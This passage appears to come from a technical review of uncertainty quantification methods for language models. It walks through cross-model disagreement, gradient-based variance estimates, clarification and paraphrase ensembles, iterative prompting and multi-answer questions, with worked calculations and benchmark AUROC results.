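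Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, let all the models generate. They start from the given-model measure but replace surprise with a measure s of how different two answers are in meaning:

total = average of 1 − s(answer from the deployed model, answer from another model)

Here s is the similarity of the two answers. The aleatoric part applies the same formula to two answers from the deployed model, and the epistemic part is the total minus the aleatoric part. This method handles paraphrases and does not require probabilities, but the epistemic part is not a KL divergence and can be negative. For example, suppose s is 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise. If the deployed model assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to two answers, and the other model always gives the first, the total is 0.40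 and the aleatoric part is 0.48. The epistemic part is then −0.08, whereas the KL divergence would be infinite.

Hamidieh and colleagues used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers. They argue that the models should cover varied but plausible answers, not be near-copies of each other, and be weighted by their credibility. Total uncertainty estimated from two answers per model had a higher average AUROC than an estimate from ten answers by one model on each of the ten tasks. The gains ranged from small on mathematics to 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. For GPT-4o's answers to short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70.

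Among the 5 per cent of answers on which the deployed model was most consistent, epistemic scores were significantly higher for wrong answers, which entropy misses, than for right ones. But the scores worked less well on tasks where the models succeeded on different questions, because a model that answers correctly looks uncertain when the others are wrong.

### Gradients in place of other models

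A gradient shows how a small change in each parameter would alter a prediction, so it can stand in for a set of nearby models. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses the gradient to approximate the variance of a token's probability p across the posterior. If g is the gradient of p and Σ the covariance matrix of the parameters, the variance is approximately gᵀΣg. The isotropic approximation assumes all parameters vary independently and by the same amount, so Σ is a constant times the identity matrix. The variance is then proportional to the squared length of g, which takes one backward pass to compute. For a longer text, the method uses the gradient of the mean token probability.

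The method estimates a variance split, not a cross-entropy split:

p̄(1 − p̄) = variance of p + average of p(1 − p)

If two models give a token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the total variance is 0.21, of which 0.04 is epistemic and 0.17 aleatoric. The gradient gives only a relative value for the epistemic part, because we don't know how much the parameters vary.

The epistemic score is also likely to miss confident errors. With two possible tokens, the gradient of one token's probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between their logits. The square of p(1 − p) is about 640 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5, so the score is very low at p = 0.99 unless the logits are extremely sensitive to the parameters.

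In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) used the approximation to study the intermediate steps that models write before an answer. They trained classifiers on 30 features describing how entropy, p(1 − p) and the gradient score change over those steps. The best classifier detected correct final answers on GSM8K with an AUROC of 0.807. Classifiers that used only the gradient score did slightly worse than those that used one of the aleatoric scores, so the success of the combined features is little evidence of the quality of the epistemic estimate. Grünefeld and colleagues chose the variance split because they consider MI intractable for language models, although Park and colleagues approximate it for next tokens.

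### Varying the prompt

Some methods keep the model fixed and vary its input. Hou and colleagues (2024) have a model write several clarifications of a question. For "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?", one clarification might be about teams and another about players. Hou and colleagues then apply the formula of the standard measure with clarifications in place of ensemble members, but reverse the labels. Disagreement between clarifications is aleatoric because it reflects an ambiguous question, and the entropy that remains after clarification is epistemic. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) builds on this work.

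Walha and colleagues replace the entropy over clusters of answers with von Neumann entropy, which accounts for degrees of similarity between answers. They convert n answers to numerical vectors, put their pairwise similarities in a matrix, divide it by n and compute the entropy of its eigenvalues. For two answers with a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, which give an entropy of 0.325 nats. Two identical answers give zero, and two completely dissimilar answers give 0.693 nats. The total uncertainty is the entropy of all the answers together, the epistemic part is the average entropy within each clarification, and the aleatoric part is the difference between the two.

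If the model always answers "New York Yankees" to the question about teams and "Yogi Berra" to the one about players, the epistemic part is zero, as it would be if the model always named the wrong player. This "epistemic" part is therefore the entropy of a single model, not its divergence from other models. Walha and colleagues report that their method estimates total and aleatoric uncertainty better than existing ones. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) finds a substantial correlation between the two parts in clarification ensembles and suggests that the aleatoric score also reflects the model's lack of knowledge.

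*Inv-Entropy* (Song, Ji and colleagues, 2025) treats variation between reworded prompts as epistemic and variation between repeated answers to one prompt as aleatoric. Labeling paraphrases differently from clarifications makes some sense, because a paraphrase should preserve the meaning of a question, while a clarification selects one of several meanings. The same formula can therefore measure instability when the prompts are paraphrases and ambiguity when they are clarifications. When the worked examples in a prompt vary instead, MI measures how much the answer depends on the choice of examples.

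Inv-Entropy itself reverses the usual direction and asks which prompts could have led to a given answer. Starting from an answer, a random walk moves to a similar answer and then to a prompt similar to the one that produced it. The score uses only the probability pᵢ of arriving back at the original prompt i:

Inv-Entropy = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

This score is neither a cross-entropy nor Shannon's conditional entropy, which averages over all combinations of prompts and answers. If all N prompts had identical vectors, each pᵢ would be 1/N and the score would be log N, whether or not the answers agreed. The method therefore needs prompts that differ enough, and Song and colleagues developed a search algorithm to produce more diverse ones.

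### Showing the model its earlier answers

Iterative prompting repeats a question with the model's earlier answers included in the prompt. Hamidieh and colleagues credit it to a 2024 paper by Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues. The idea is that including an earlier answer should not affect the response of a model that has learned several acceptable answers, while a model that has not learned the answer may repeat it.

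Suppose a model's first answer is equally likely to be "Royalists" or "Parliamentarians". If its second answer is also equally likely to be either, whatever the first was, the mutual information (MI) between the two answers is zero. If it repeats the first answer with probability 0.9, the MI is the entropy of the second answer minus its entropy given the first, or 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. This is the MI between two answers from one model, not between an answer and the choice of model.

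Even so, the MI is related to the epistemic part of a cross-entropy. If successive true answers are independent, the KL divergence from the model's joint distribution over both answers to the true one is at least this MI, because the product of the model's two separate answer distributions is closer to its joint distribution than any other distribution with independent answers. The MI therefore gives a lower bound on the error of the model's joint predictions without requiring a second model.

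The limit can be zero for a model that assigns high probability to a wrong answer and is unaffected by the suggestion, and it can be high for a model that answers correctly without the suggestion but tends to copy from its prompt. Hamidieh and colleagues note that the reported gains are mainly on questions with several answers.

### Questions with several correct answers

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) asked whether these scores still measure epistemic uncertainty when the true answer varies. They use the true distribution as the first argument of the cross-entropy, so the epistemic part is the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's prediction.

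If only one answer is correct, this divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives that answer, and the model's entropy must be informative about it. Suppose there are two possible answers. If the entropy is at least 0.5 nats, neither answer can have a probability above about 0.8, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.22 nats. If the entropy is lower, one answer has a probability of at least 0.8, and the epistemic uncertainty is at most 0.22 nats if that answer is right and at least 1.61 nats if it is wrong. A model with a low average loss cannot often give such a high probability to a wrong answer. For instance, if its average loss is 0.2 nats and 80 per cent of its predictions have entropy below 0.5 nats, at least 84 per cent of those predictions must have epistemic uncertainty of at most 0.22 nats.

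This link does not hold when several answers are correct. For any prediction, the true distribution over answers could match it exactly, or could put all its weight on the answer with the lowest predicted probability. No function of the prediction alone can distinguish these two cases.

MI has a similar problem. Suppose three models must name one component of the fire triangle, and one is certain of heat, another of fuel and the third of oxygen. MI is then at its maximum of 1.099 nats. But if the true answers are evenly distributed, the averaged prediction is perfect and its epistemic uncertainty is zero. This argument assumes that the averaged distribution is used for prediction. Each individual model has infinite divergence from the true distribution, so the example is not an objection to comparing a single deployed model with others.

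To test the theory, Tomov and colleagues estimated true answer distributions for 468 questions from the MAQA dataset and 2,553 from AmbigQA, by counting how often Wikipedia mentions each answer together with keywords from the question. For a princess in the film *Frozen*, they counted 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. They then measured how often each score ranked two questions in the right order of epistemic uncertainty, with 0.5 as chance. The table gives averages over instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B; the last row treats the three as an ensemble:

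| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Small network trained on internal states | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| MI between the three models | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

All the scores performed close to chance on MAQA, including iterative prompting, which was designed for questions with several answers. On the most ambiguous questions, many scores ranked epistemic uncertainty in the wrong order more often than not.

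This test is demanding because of how it defines the truth. A model that gives Elsa a probability of 0.99 and Anna 0.01 has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.89 nats, although both answers are correct. In the tests of *Why Don't You Know?*, which accepted any correct answer, entropy still did clearly better than a random ranking. Entropy is therefore still somewhat useful for finding wrong answers to such questions, even if it cannot show whether a model's probabilities match the frequencies in Wikipedia. Tomov and colleagues did not test RMI or the given-model measure.

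### Three sources instead of two

Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is too limited for systems that interact with users. Taparia and colleagues instead propose three sources of uncertainty: ambiguous input, gaps in the model's knowledge, and randomness in decoding. They vary one source at a time and compute the semantic entropy of the resulting answers. They use five paraphrases of the question for input ambiguity, the five adapters described earlier for knowledge gaps, and five random samples from one model for decoding randomness.

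On TriviaQA, random samples detected Llama 3 8B's wrong answers best, with an AUROC of 0.731, compared with 0.705 for paraphrases. For Gemma 3 27B, paraphrases did better, at 0.761 compared with 0.636 for random samples. On GSM8K, both methods were close to chance for Llama and well below it for Gemma, at 0.334 for paraphrases and 0.383 for random samples. Answers counted as correct if they passed a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3, which may have penalised long answers.

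The three scores do not add up to a total. Taparia and colleagues acknowledge that the sources overlap, since an ambiguous question can also make random samples more varied. The scores also measure more than their names suggest. Random samples differ when a model is unsure of a fact, so the "decoding randomness" score partly reflects missing knowledge. Similarly, a model that gives different answers to paraphrases of a question may lack the knowledge to answer any of them.

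*Why Don't You Know?* also distinguishes three sources of uncertainty, but they are missing knowledge, several valid answers and an ambiguous question. It separates them by constructing questions of each type, not by splitting a score. Each source calls for a different response. A question with several valid answers may need no special handling, while an ambiguous one is best resolved by asking the user what they meant. A cross-entropy split cannot distinguish these two kinds of question, because both can raise the deployed model's entropy in the same way.
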